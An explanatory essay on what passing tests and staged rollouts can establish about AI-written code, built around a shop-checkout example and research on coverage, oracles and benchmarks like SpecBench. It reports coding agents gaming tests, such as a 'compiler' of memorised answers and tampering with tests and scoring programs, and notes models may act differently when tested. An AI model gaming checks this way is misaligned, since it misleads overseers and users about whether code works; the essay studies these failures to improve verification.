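# Whether passing tests and staged rollouts certify AI-written code and AI behaviour

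## Tests, staged rollouts and what it means to certify software

Software teams constantly change programs that people already use, and most changes go through two checks. One is a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. If a test fails, the team doesn't release the change. The other is a staged rollout, in which the team gives the new version to a few users, watches for trouble, and widens the release if none appears.

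Testing and staged rollouts developed around code that people wrote. At some companies, AI systems now write most of the new code, often while running the same tests that will determine whether it ships. AI companies also test their own models and release them gradually before making them available to everyone. In both cases, someone has to decide how much they can conclude from passed tests and a rollout with no reported problems.

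### One change, from request to release

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants customers to be able to enter discount codes at checkout. She gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files, run programs and act on the results without a person typing each command.

The *specification* is the full statement of what the software must and must not do. The owner writes part of it down:

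- The code SAVE10 takes 10% off the price of the goods.
- Shipping costs $5, and is free if the customer pays $50 or more for the goods.
- Each account can use a code once.
- The checkout refuses expired codes.

The rest of the specification is implied. Nobody writes down that the checkout must not charge a card twice, but code that charges it twice still violates the specification.

The agent writes the code and runs the tests. Every test needs a *test oracle*, the means of judging whether an observed output is right. For a $40 basket with SAVE10, the oracle is $41, which someone worked out beforehand by adding $5 shipping to $36 for the goods. An oracle can also be a reference program, a rule ("a discount code never raises the price of the goods") or a person checking the receipt.

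*Visible tests* are tests that the code's author, human or AI, can read or run while writing the code. *Held-out tests* check the same specification but are hidden from the author and run afterwards. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of thirty large programming tasks for coding agents, uses both kinds. Its visible tests check one feature at a time, and its held-out tests combine features, as real use would. In the database task, for example, the visible tests join tables and group rows separately, and a held-out test does both in one query. The held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass them.

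Now suppose the agent's checkout code makes a small mistake, and decides on free shipping *before* it takes off the discount.

| Test | Goods | Code | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | $40 | SAVE10 | $41.00 | $41.00 |
| Visible | $60 | none | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| Visible | $100 | SAVE10 | $90.00 | $90.00 |
| Held-out | $54 | SAVE10 | $53.60 | $48.60 |

The visible suite passes even though the code violates the specification, which makes this a *false pass*. The third test combines a discount with free shipping but misses the fault, because a $100 basket is above the threshold both before and after the discount. Only baskets from $50 to about $55.50 expose the fault, and the held-out test catches it because someone happened to pick $54.

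A person or another AI system then reviews the change and either asks for corrections or approves it. Approved code merges into the shop's main body of code.

Then the shop begins a *staged rollout*, releasing the change to growing shares of users or servers and deciding at each step whether to continue. It might start with 1% of shoppers, then go to 10%, then half, then everyone. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large services, calls the part of the service with the change "the canary" and the rest "the control". If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, the team pauses the rollout or does a *rollback*, which *Canary Release* (2014) describes as rerouting users to the old version until the team has fixed the problem. A rollback is quick, but it only helps future orders, so the shop still owes a refund to anyone the checkout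 has overcharged.

### A bug, a fitted program and a missing rule

The shipping mistake is an ordinary bug. The agent tried to implement the rule and got the order of two steps wrong, as a person might have. More thorough tests would probably have found it.

A program can also be wrong because its author fitted it to the tests. The crudest version would store the three visible baskets and return their expected totals without calculating anything. One agent in SpecBench produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. A subtler version for the shop would take 10% off whenever a customer enters *any* valid code, because SAVE10 is the only code in the tests. It would work until the owner creates SAVE20. Satisfying the measured objective without the intended one is called *specification gaming*, though many papers call it reward hacking. Adding visible tests helps less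 here than with an ordinary bug, since the agent can fit the program to the new tests too.

Test results don't always show whether code was written to game the tests or just has a bug. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. But the shipping bug would produce the same kind of gap, even though nobody gamed the tests. The gap is good evidence that visible tests overstate quality, but weaker evidence about why they do.

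The remaining possibility is that the code does everything the specification requires, but the specification leaves out something that mattered. The owner asked for one use per *account*. Suppose members of a bargain-hunting forum find SAVE10 and open a new account for every order. The checkout behaves correctly and passes every test that follows from the owner's rules, including held-out ones, but the shop loses money. None of these is a false pass, because the code hasn't violated the specification. To prevent the loss, someone would have had to ask what the one-use rule was for.

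### What it would take to certify the checkout

To *certify* software is to justify, at a stated confidence, a claim about its behaviour beyond the cases anyone has observed. For example, the shop might claim with 95% confidence that the checkout charges a wrong total on fewer than one order in 10,000, provided that future orders resemble last year's. This claim specifies a kind of failure, a limit on its rate, a degree of confidence and a population of orders. The population matters because a failure rate means little without an *operational profile*, the engineers' term for the distribution of inputs and conditions in real use. The shipping bug would appear often in a shop that sells mostly $52 items but hardly ever in one that sells mostly $20 items.

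Software can also be certified by mathematical proof, which can cover every possible basket if someone can state the rules precisely enough. But proofs and statistical bounds both concern only whether the software meets its specification, so neither would have protected the shop from the forum.

A passing test suite by itself supports a weaker claim, that the software showed no fault on the particular baskets in the suite. That may be good grounds for optimism, especially if a careful person chose the baskets to be difficult, but it doesn't establish a failure rate for next month's orders.

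A clean rollout supports a different weak claim, that harm has been limited so far. Suppose the shop takes 20,000 orders a day, one order in ten uses a discount code, and one in twenty of those triggers the shipping bug. The bug then affects one order in 200, which is fifty times the limit in the certificate above. During a one-day rollout to 1% of shoppers, the new version handles 200 orders and gets about one of them wrong. That order completes normally, and the customer, who has saved $5, doesn't complain. The team sees no problem, correctly concludes that the first stage did little damage, and proceeds to full release, where the same bug costs $500 a day.

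These limits would not surprise the people who recommend staged rollouts. According to Google's chapter, testing should give "reasonable confidence" before a release, but test environments differ from production, tests probably don't cover every scenario, and some defects will get through. Releasing to a few users first limits the harm from those defects, and a team can get that benefit without having certified the software.

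### When an AI system writes the code

By the companies' own figures, this now seems to be the usual case at the leading AI developers. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Pichai (2026) reports that 75% of Google's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn.

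Both figures are self-reported by companies that sell AI coding tools, and they measure different things. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude, and says its attribution has gaps. Its filing to sell shares to the public gives a newer figure of over 90% of "contributions" in September 2026, but as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the filing doesn't define a contribution. The share seems to be much lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) cites a study, published in the journal *Science* that January, which attributed about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub to AI.

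Passing tests is weaker evidence that code is correct when an AI wrote it, most directly because the AI can keep trying until it passes. In the SpecBench set-up, an agent writes code, runs the visible tests, revises and runs them again, for as many steps as the experimenters allow. Suppose that a wrong version of the checkout has a 5% chance of passing the visible suite. If an agent makes fifty independent attempts, all of them wrong, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and the agent hands in the version that passed. Real attempts aren't independent, and many of them are real improvements, so 92% is much too high as a forecast, but repeated attempts still make it more likely that wrong code passes. A suite is therefore a stronger check on code that someone wrote without it than on code that someone kept revising until it passed. People also revise until the tests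 pass, but more slowly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one proposed change at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

The agent may also write the tests. If it has misread the shipping rule, it will use the same misreading to calculate the expected total for a $54 basket, get $48.60, and its code will pass. The test then shows only that the code matches the agent's reading of the rule. Review has the same problem when agents do it. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes Claude as the "primary creator and reviewer" of the company's code. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by an AI code review vendor, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review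 code those agents wrote. A second agent that starts without the first one's working notes will catch some mistakes, but it is less clear whether it will catch a misreading that both are prone to.

The amount of code is also a problem. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of a post Anthropic published on 15 October 2026, the company's main repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, which works out to nearly six changes a day per employee, including lawyers and recruiters. In June, Favaro and Clark had already called human code review a new bottleneck.

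Companies have responded by asking people to review less. When Anthropic first described its automated reviewer, in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the tool could comment on a change but not approve it, which was "still a human call". By October, according to @IT, the team behind Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) was sorting changes by risk. The riskiest needed two human approvals, ordinary product changes needed one, and low-risk changes could merge with none if the automated checks and AI reviews found no problems. Outside AI labs, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe an agent at the web-hosting company Vercel that reviews and merges more than half of the proposed changes to one of the company's largest codebases.

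The Claude Code team reports that the share of changes it had to undo fell by over 40% between June and September, while the number of merged changes more than doubled. That is encouraging, but it is evidence only that harm has been limited so far, and it comes from the company itself. A team undoes only the faults it notices, so the count would miss a bug like the shop's shipping error, which quietly gives away $5 at a time.

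The owner therefore has to rely more on the checks for the discount code than she used to. When a colleague wrote the checkout, she could also rely on him to have understood the rules and on another colleague to have read the code. If one agent writes it and another approves it, the tests and the rollout may be most of what she has to rely on.

### When the AI system is itself the release

So far the AI system has been the author, and what it has written for release to customers has been ordinary code. Once the code that applies discounts has merged, the agent has no further role. Given the same basket, discount code, date and record of past orders, the checkout calculates the same total every time, and anyone who doubts it can read the program or run it again.

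Now suppose the shop instead releases a chat assistant that can offer discounts to unhappy customers. The product is now the AI system's own behaviour. The assistant composes each reply afresh, customers may write anything, and there is no simple way to check whether a reply follows a rule like "be generous when we are at fault". Checkout code does the same thing in a test as in the shop unless someone wrote it to do otherwise, but an AI system may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and act differently as a result. An assistant that does well in tests may therefore still behave differently with real customers.

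The two cases can occur in one product. Claude largely wrote Claude Code, which also runs Claude. @IT's summary lists changes to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that steer the model, among the sensitive edits that need one human approval. Such an edit may be a few words long and go through the same pipeline as any other code change, but it changes how an AI system behaves.

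## What a passing test suite establishes

The shop's checkout always calculates the same total from the same inputs, so a passed test shows that the code is correct for the tested inputs, as long as the expected total is right. It doesn't show that the code is correct for other inputs, such as the $54 basket where the agent's code goes wrong.

The best-known statement of this limit comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His university's computer had a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 pairs, at a few tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers could try only a negligible fraction of the pairs and might miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". He repeated the point in another essay,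 *On the reliability of programs*, and added that he didn't expect automatic test generators to help much.

"Never" is slightly too strong because a tester can try every input if there are few enough of them, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. The checkout has 40,000 totals to calculate for baskets up to $200, priced in whole cents, with and without SAVE10, and a computer could do that in well under a second. But the checkout also has to handle expiry dates, past orders and two orders arriving at once, and the combinations soon become too many to try.

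Dijkstra's answer was to look inside the program. If someone reads the checkout code and sees that it treats all baskets above a certain price alike, they need to test only a few of those baskets. Their reasoning about the code covers the rest, so this approach works less well if nobody has read the code.

### The oracle problem

Even if the shop ran all 40,000 baskets, someone would still have to say what the right totals are. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*. Nobody will work out 40,000 totals by hand. A second program could calculate them, but someone would then have to check that program.

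General rules take less work, but they can be too weak or too strong. Both the agent's $48.60 for the $54 basket and the correct $53.60 satisfy the rule "a discount code never raises the total". A test that enforced the rule "a bigger basket never costs less" would reject correct code. With SAVE10, $55 of goods correctly costs $54.50 including shipping, while $56 of goods costs $50.40 because the discounted price is still high enough for free shipping.

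When AI systems write checks, they sometimes accept faulty programs and sometimes reject correct ones. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 291 written requirements from 13 Python repositories. Each requirement came with a correct program, at least one correct alternative, and a program that violated the requirement. Each of four coding agents saw the requirement and the first program, then wrote checks and the inputs to run them on. An agent succeeded on a task only if its checks rejected the violation and accepted every correct program. The agents succeeded on 45% to 63% of tasks. They missed the violation on 18% to 35% and rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%.

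The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only violations that had already passed the project's own test suite, so the figures don't measure how often an agent's tests would miss an ordinary mistake. They do show 291 false passes in real projects.

The more worrying result for AI-written code comes from a variation on 100 of the tasks, in which the agents saw the violating program instead of the correct one. They were still told to treat the written requirement as the standard, but their success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught 66% of the violations when it saw the correct program, but only 33% when it saw the violating one. GPT-5.6 Sol still caught most of them, but its checks rejected the correct program on 29% of tasks, up from 4%. An agent that tests its own faulty code is in a similar position, and it may also have misread the requirement.

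A smaller example shows how this happens. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a function that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. A faulty version reported that "abc" and "abc" differed if the program stored them in different formats. A language model given the correct version wrote a test requiring the two to be equal. Given the faulty version, it wrote a test requiring them to be different, which would pass on the faulty code and fail on the repaired code.

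### Coverage and mutation score

Nobody can count the faults a suite would miss, so developers use substitutes. The most common is *code coverage*, the share of the program that runs during the tests. Statement coverage counts the instructions that run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs, but high coverage is less informative. For example, the agent's checkout makes two decisions when it calculates a total: whether the goods cost at least $50, and whether there is a discount to apply. The shop's three visible tests cover both outcomes of each decision, so they reach 100% coverage of that calculation and still miss the shipping bug.

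*Mutation score* is a more demanding measure. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a changed number or a reversed condition. These copies are called mutants. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. (Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them, and researchers try to leave those out.)

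One mutant of the checkout might give free shipping from $60 instead of $50. All three visible tests pass on it, which would alert a developer that no test covers baskets just above $50. She might then add a test with a $54 basket. If the basket has no discount code, the test kills the mutant but misses the shipping bug, because the agent's code handles undiscounted baskets correctly. To find the bug, she has to include the discount code and work out the expected total from the shop's rules instead of copying it from the program's output.

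In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested how well coverage predicts whether a suite will catch faults. They built 31,000 test suites by drawing tests at random from those of five large Java programs, then measured each suite's coverage and how many mutants (copies of the program with a small fault added) it detected. Suites with more coverage usually detected more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, where 1 would mean that coverage and mutants detected rank the suites identically. They recommended using coverage to find untested code, but not as a target.

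Chen, Gopinath and colleagues dispute this comparison in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), which Holmes also co-authored. They argue that it is a mistake to hold suite size fixed. Developers often write one test per function or use, so coverage and size grow together, and a random draw of exactly 100 tests doesn't resemble a suite a developer would write. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of 250 Java projects, by Gopinath and others, which found that coverage correlated strongly with mutants killed and that adding suite size to the model brought no benefit.

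Researchers also dispute whether mutants are a good substitute for real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, studied 357 real faults and, according to Chen and colleagues' review, found that mutation score predicted their detection better than statement coverage did. Papadakis and colleagues later found only a weak relationship between mutation score and real-fault detection once they held suite size fixed. Much of the disagreement seems to be about which suites to compare. A team that adds tests to cover untested code will probably catch more faults, but it can learn little from a coverage figure alone about how many it will still miss.

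How well coverage predicts whether AI-written tests will catch bugs depends heavily on whether the code was already correct. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen collected about 101,000 tests from 11 language models, covering 318 Java methods with known real bugs. When the models saw the repaired code, those with higher average branch coverage also tended to write tests that caught more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model configurations. Coverage could therefore help a team choose a model, but it is much less useful for judging a particular suite, because correlations among suites from a single model were weak. When the models saw the buggy code, coverage predicted bug detection poorly in every comparison the researchers made. Mutation testing can't be used in that case, because it requires a suite that passes on the current code, which excludes the tests that expose the bug.

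Coverage is also uninformative when every suite covers nearly all the code. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), coverage was close to 100% while mutation scores varied, and the correlation between the two was about 0.1. Suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores, perhaps because the models wrote more tests for more complicated code.

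### From passed tests to a failure rate

If the shop wants a failure rate, it can draw test orders at random from the operational profile, for example from last year's orders, instead of picking baskets that look tricky. It can then check the new checkout's total for each order.

Let p be the unknown probability that the checkout gets a random order wrong. It gets one random order right with probability 1 − p, and n of them all right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run of n orders would be very lucky. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which a clean run would have less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining value of p solves

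(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Random orders, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 222 | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

This is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above the limit, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this checkout is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how good the code was likely to be before anyone tested it.

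The shipping bug affects one order in 200, or 0.5%. A random sample of 222 orders would miss it about a third of the time, since 0.995^222 is 0.33. The owner could then correctly report a limit of 1.3% even though the bug was still there. To support the claim that fewer than one order in 10,000 gets a wrong total, she would need to test about 30,000 orders without finding an error. That is feasible for a checkout, but some safety-critical software needs much lower error rates, which can make the required number of tests infeasible.

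The calculation assumes random draws, and most test suites aren't random samples. Developers deliberately pick boundary values, empty baskets and other awkward cases. This is usually a better way to find bugs, but 222 tests chosen this way don't support a 1.3% limit. Even a random sample describes only the orders it was drawn from, so the limit no longer holds if the shop's mix of orders changes.

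The limit also depends on a correct oracle. If the oracle detects only half of the wrong totals, a clean run limits only the failures the oracle can detect, and the limit on all failures doubles to about 2.7%. If the oracle has the same error as the code, such as giving free shipping too early, a clean run puts no limit on that error.

Finally, the formula assumes that nobody chose or adjusted the code to pass these particular tests. It works because bad code would probably fail somewhere in a random sample. But a program that stores the 222 answers will pass every time, even if it gets every other order wrong. An agent that honestly revises its code until the tests pass causes the same problem, because it stops only after a clean run. The shop can get a valid limit by drawing 222 new orders and running the finished code on them once. If the code fails and the agent repairs it, the shop needs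 another fresh sample.

### When the tests choose the code

When an agent produces several versions and the shop keeps one that passes, a more useful question is how likely a passing version is to be correct. That depends on what the agent tends to produce. Let c be the share of its candidates that are correct, and f the probability that a wrong candidate passes. If correct candidates always pass, then

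P(correct given pass) = c / (c + (1 − c)f).

If c = 0.2, 200 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and all of them pass. If f = 0.05, 40 of the 800 wrong ones also pass. So 200 of the 240 passing candidates, or 83%, are correct.

| Correct candidates (c) | False-pass probability (f) | Passing candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 83% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

In the second row, the agent has seen which tests failed and changed its code in response, so half of the wrong candidates now pass. The suite hasn't changed, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that the code is correct. A pass multiplies the odds of correct code by 1/f, which is 20 at f = 0.05 and 2 at f = 0.5.

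The second row slightly understates the benefit of feedback, because a failing test also helps an agent find real mistakes, which raises c. To get back to 83% with f at 0.5, c would have to rise from 20% to about 71%. Feedback may well do that on easy tasks. If c rises by less, the shop could end up with more correct programs overall but less reason to trust any particular one that passed.

Training can raise f as well. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how AI developers reward models in training when their code passes tests. A false pass then rewards the model for wrong code. The team argues that this optimisation widens the gap between what the tests measure and what people wanted, which suggests that a suite with a low f for last year's model may have a higher f for next year's. The size of the gap between visible and held-out tests has to be measured.

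Tests can also reject correct code. The Qwen Team found training tasks whose tests required a typo in the output. If a suite rejects a fifth of correct candidates, the 83% falls only to 80%. However, an agent that revises until the tests pass may break a correct program to satisfy a bad test.

The third row of the table shows a hard task, where only one candidate in 1,000 is correct. The tests are as strict as in the first row, but 98% of passing candidates are wrong because many more of the candidates were wrong to begin with.

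If each attempt is independent and the agent learns nothing from its failures, retrying doesn't change these percentages for a single task. A version that first passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. But retrying does make hard tasks more likely to end in a pass. On the hard task, a single attempt passes about 5% of the time, so the shop usually gets no passing version. With fifty attempts, it gets one 93% of the time, and that version is still wrong in 98% of those cases.

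The effect on a whole backlog can be large. Suppose the shop gives the agent 100 ordinary tasks with c = 0.2 and 100 hard ones with c = 0.001, and f is 0.05 for both. With one attempt per task, about 29 tasks pass and 69% of the passing code is correct. With fifty attempts per task, about 193 pass and only 44% of the passing code is correct. The shop gets about four times as much correct code, but it also gets about 108 wrong programs that pass every test, instead of nine.

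Dijkstra pointed out that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability about p^N. By the same calculation, ten independent changes that are each 83% likely to be correct have a 16% chance of all being correct.

### What tests still catch

Tests can be worth running even when a pass proves little. In the hard-task example, they reject 95% of the wrong candidates, which a team without tests could not have told from the rest. The 2% figure is a reason not to trust candidates that pass, but a failure is still useful information, at least when the test itself is correct.

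Regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, are particularly useful here. The expected results often come from behaviour that people have already used and accepted, so the oracle problem is smaller. If an agent adds gift cards to a working checkout and breaks the discount rule, an old test for a $54 basket with SAVE10 will catch it, provided the agent doesn't edit the test. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen also found coverage informative in this setting. But regression tests preserve old mistakes. If someone generates them from the agent's faulty checkout, one may expect $48.60 and will fail when a developer fixes the bug.

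Tests for new code are much more useful if someone writes them from the specification without seeing the program. Zhong and colleagues' experiment suggests why, since the agents' checks got much worse when the agents could see faulty code. The shop owner could work out totals for a dozen baskets herself and keep them from the agent until it has finished. If her tests and the agent's each pass 5% of wrong programs, and their errors are independent, only one wrong program in 400 passes both. That raises the chance that passing code is correct from 83% to 99% for the ordinary task and from 2% to 29% for the hard one. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the owner may overlook some of the same cases as the agent.

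## How AI-written code passes tests without meeting the specification

The shop's visible tests missed the shipping bug by bad luck, but such misses are much less a matter of luck when an agent fits its program to the tests.

The general problem is older than coding agents. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, made the observation now known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". AI researchers ran into the same problem when they trained systems to maximise a score, and in 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collected examples under the name "specification gaming". The name is a little awkward for software, because the agent games the tests and in doing so violates the specification, meaning everything the owner wants.

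Joar Skalse and colleagues formalised this idea in 2022. They treat the measured score as a proxy for a true objective and ask whether the proxy can rise while results on the true objective get worse. For the shop, the proxy is the share of tests passed and the true objective is charging every customer correctly. Zhao and colleagues summarise the main result as a proof that almost every proxy can be hacked in this way. So the owner probably can't write a test suite that no program could game, but the proof doesn't show how often an agent will game one.

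### What gaming looks like in code

Most of the reported cases take one of four forms:

- The program stores the answers to the tests.
- Features work alone but not together. Discount codes pass their tests and gift cards pass theirs, but an order that uses both gets the wrong total.
- The agent puts its effort where the tests look. Suppose the owner wants a discount module that her website and her phone app can share, but the tests only open the website. The agent writes the discount rules straight into the web page, and the module does nothing.
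- The agent changes the tests, or the program that runs and scores them, so that wrong code passes.

An agent is unlikely to alter a test by accident, but features that fail in combination are often just the result of poor engineering, and the agent may not have detected the problem.

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, reports an automated review of one model's attempts to repair real software during training. The review flagged 30% of the attempts for fitting code to the visible tests, 3.7% for tampering with the tests and 8.3% for tampering with the scoring program, even though the team had already closed off some known shortcuts. The flagged attempts did worse than average, perhaps because agents mostly resort to these behaviours when they are stuck. About 60% of all attempts passed, compared with 52% of those fitted to the visible tests and 41% of those that tampered with scoring.

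Finding an existing solution worked better. It happened in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed. Copying a solution inflates a model's score, but it may not produce a false pass, since the copied fix may well be correct. It also wouldn't help an agent at the shop, because nobody has published code for the owner's discount rules.

### SpecBench

SpecBench is the most direct attempt to measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. The reference programs for its thirty tasks range from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests of single features and 93 held-out tests that combine features. Each reference program passes both suites, and the written specification given to the agent includes a warning that people will use the features together.

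Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent for improvements and used one of three search methods to choose which version to build on. For each finished program, they measured the gap between its pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

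Visible pass rates were close to 100% for nearly every combination of agent and search method, but held-out pass rates varied widely, so comparing visible pass rates would have been almost no help in choosing between two models. Claude Code's visible pass rate was on average 43 to 48 percentage points higher than its held-out rate, depending on the search method. Models with higher scores on a general-knowledge test had smaller gaps, but all had some gap.

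The gap also grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract rounds this to 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to possible interactions between features, which multiply much faster than the features themselves. That seems plausible, but the long tasks also had fewer tests per line of code. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,000 lines of code, or roughly ten per thousand lines. The long tasks averaged 54 for about 46,000 lines, or just over one per thousand. Some of the growth may therefore come from using about the same number of tests to cover nine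 times as much code.

Some individual programs show how the gap arises:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" made of stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Real compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% |

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. Codex first wrote a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, which handled about half of the visible tests. Later in the run it produced the 2,900-line table of memorised inputs. Codex had used an existing compiler to work out what each visible test program should print, and its own "compiler" just looked up the answer. The search program picked the table over the real compiler because the table's visible score was 44 points higher, even though its held-out score was 43 points lower. This closely fits Skalse and colleagues' definition. The search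 program, which took no account of the code's purpose, also contributed to the gaming by choosing which version to keep.

In the SQL database, the agent wrote separate code for each kind of operation. Joining two tables worked, and so did grouping rows, but a query that did both failed because the grouping code didn't handle columns that came from a join. The 35% figure is rough because this task has only 11 held-out tests, so a single test moves the score by nine points.

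Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. The same team had found something similar in an earlier study, in which agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of each piece on its own, and the real goal was to speed up the training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100. The team calls this reward hacking too, but some of the gap must have another cause, because code can be truly faster and still make little difference to the system around it.

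Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite, with mixed results. On the SQL task the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, although with 11 held-out tests that means only about three more passed. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. They interpret this to mean that extra tests help an agent that could have built the feature properly but had no reason to. Extra tests may do harm when the task is too difficult for the agent, which then patches one failure after another without fixing the design.

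### How much of the gap is gaming

As with the shipping bug, a gap can appear without any gaming, and inability alone can make it large. Suppose an honest agent never looks at the tests and gets each feature right 97% of the time. It passes about 97% of the single-feature tests. If the faults are independent, it passes a held-out test that needs ten features to work with probability 0.97^10, or about 74%, which leaves a gap of 23 points.

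The measure can also miss bad programs. A program that fails every test in both suites has a gap of zero, and some of the non-working C compilers in the experiment also had one. Judging a program therefore requires both the gap and the held-out score.

Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs suggests that agents fall short of the specification more often through inability than by gaming the tests. They sorted the results into genuine solutions, features that failed in combination, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits, and found that deliberate exploits like the memorised compiler were rare. They write that the agent was not deliberately reward hacking when it built the SQL database.

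The cause of the error hardly matters when the shop owner is deciding whether to release the checkout, because the customer pays the wrong total either way. It matters more when she decides how to fix it. If the agent couldn't work out how discounts and gift cards interact, a better model or a clearer specification might help. If the agent wrote code just to pass the tests, she needs tests it can't see.

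### Claude's C Compiler

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work in parallel on a C compiler. After two weeks and just under $20,000 in usage costs, the compiler could build the Linux kernel. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of his own effort went into the tests and the working environment. He thought the checks had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

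Zhao and colleagues later ran this compiler on SpecBench's tests, which were not used in the project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests (45 of 46) and 83.3% of the held-out tests (249 of 299). This 14.5-point gap is much smaller than the median gap of 55 points for agents that attempted the same task in SpecBench.

The compiler handled correct programs well, but nearly all of the failures occurred because it also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that declares the same variable twice or passes three numbers to a function that takes two. Claude had worked against the GCC torture suite, a well-known collection of over 900 C programs that checks whether valid programs produce the right output, but not whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. The tests for the discount checkout have the same gap. The owner's rules require the checkout to refuse expired codes, but none of her visible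 tests tries one.

The 83.3% pass rate probably overstates how well the compiler works, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests come from that same torture suite, which was hidden from SpecBench's agents but not from Claude. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed 99 of the remaining 149, or about 66%.

Accounts of the LLM-generated C compiler differ. Zhao and colleagues describe a 186,000-line program, built under continuous human supervision, that passes the full torture suite. Carlini reports 100,000 lines, no active human intervention and a 99% pass rate. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026), an outside review, counts 106,000 lines. The disagreement about supervision matters because Zhao and colleagues use the case to argue that even careful human guidance leaves a gap. If Carlini's account is right, the human guidance came mainly through the tests, and the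 gap is in what the tests did not check.

The reviewer, who has written industrial compilers, had noticed the missing error checks in February but blamed the training data. Published C code mostly compiles, so a model trained on it gets few examples of the errors a compiler must catch. Both explanations could be true. The training data may explain why Claude didn't add error checks unprompted, and the test suite explains why nothing prompted it to add them later. The test suite is easier to fix because, as the reviewer points out, a free collection of tests for these errors already exists.

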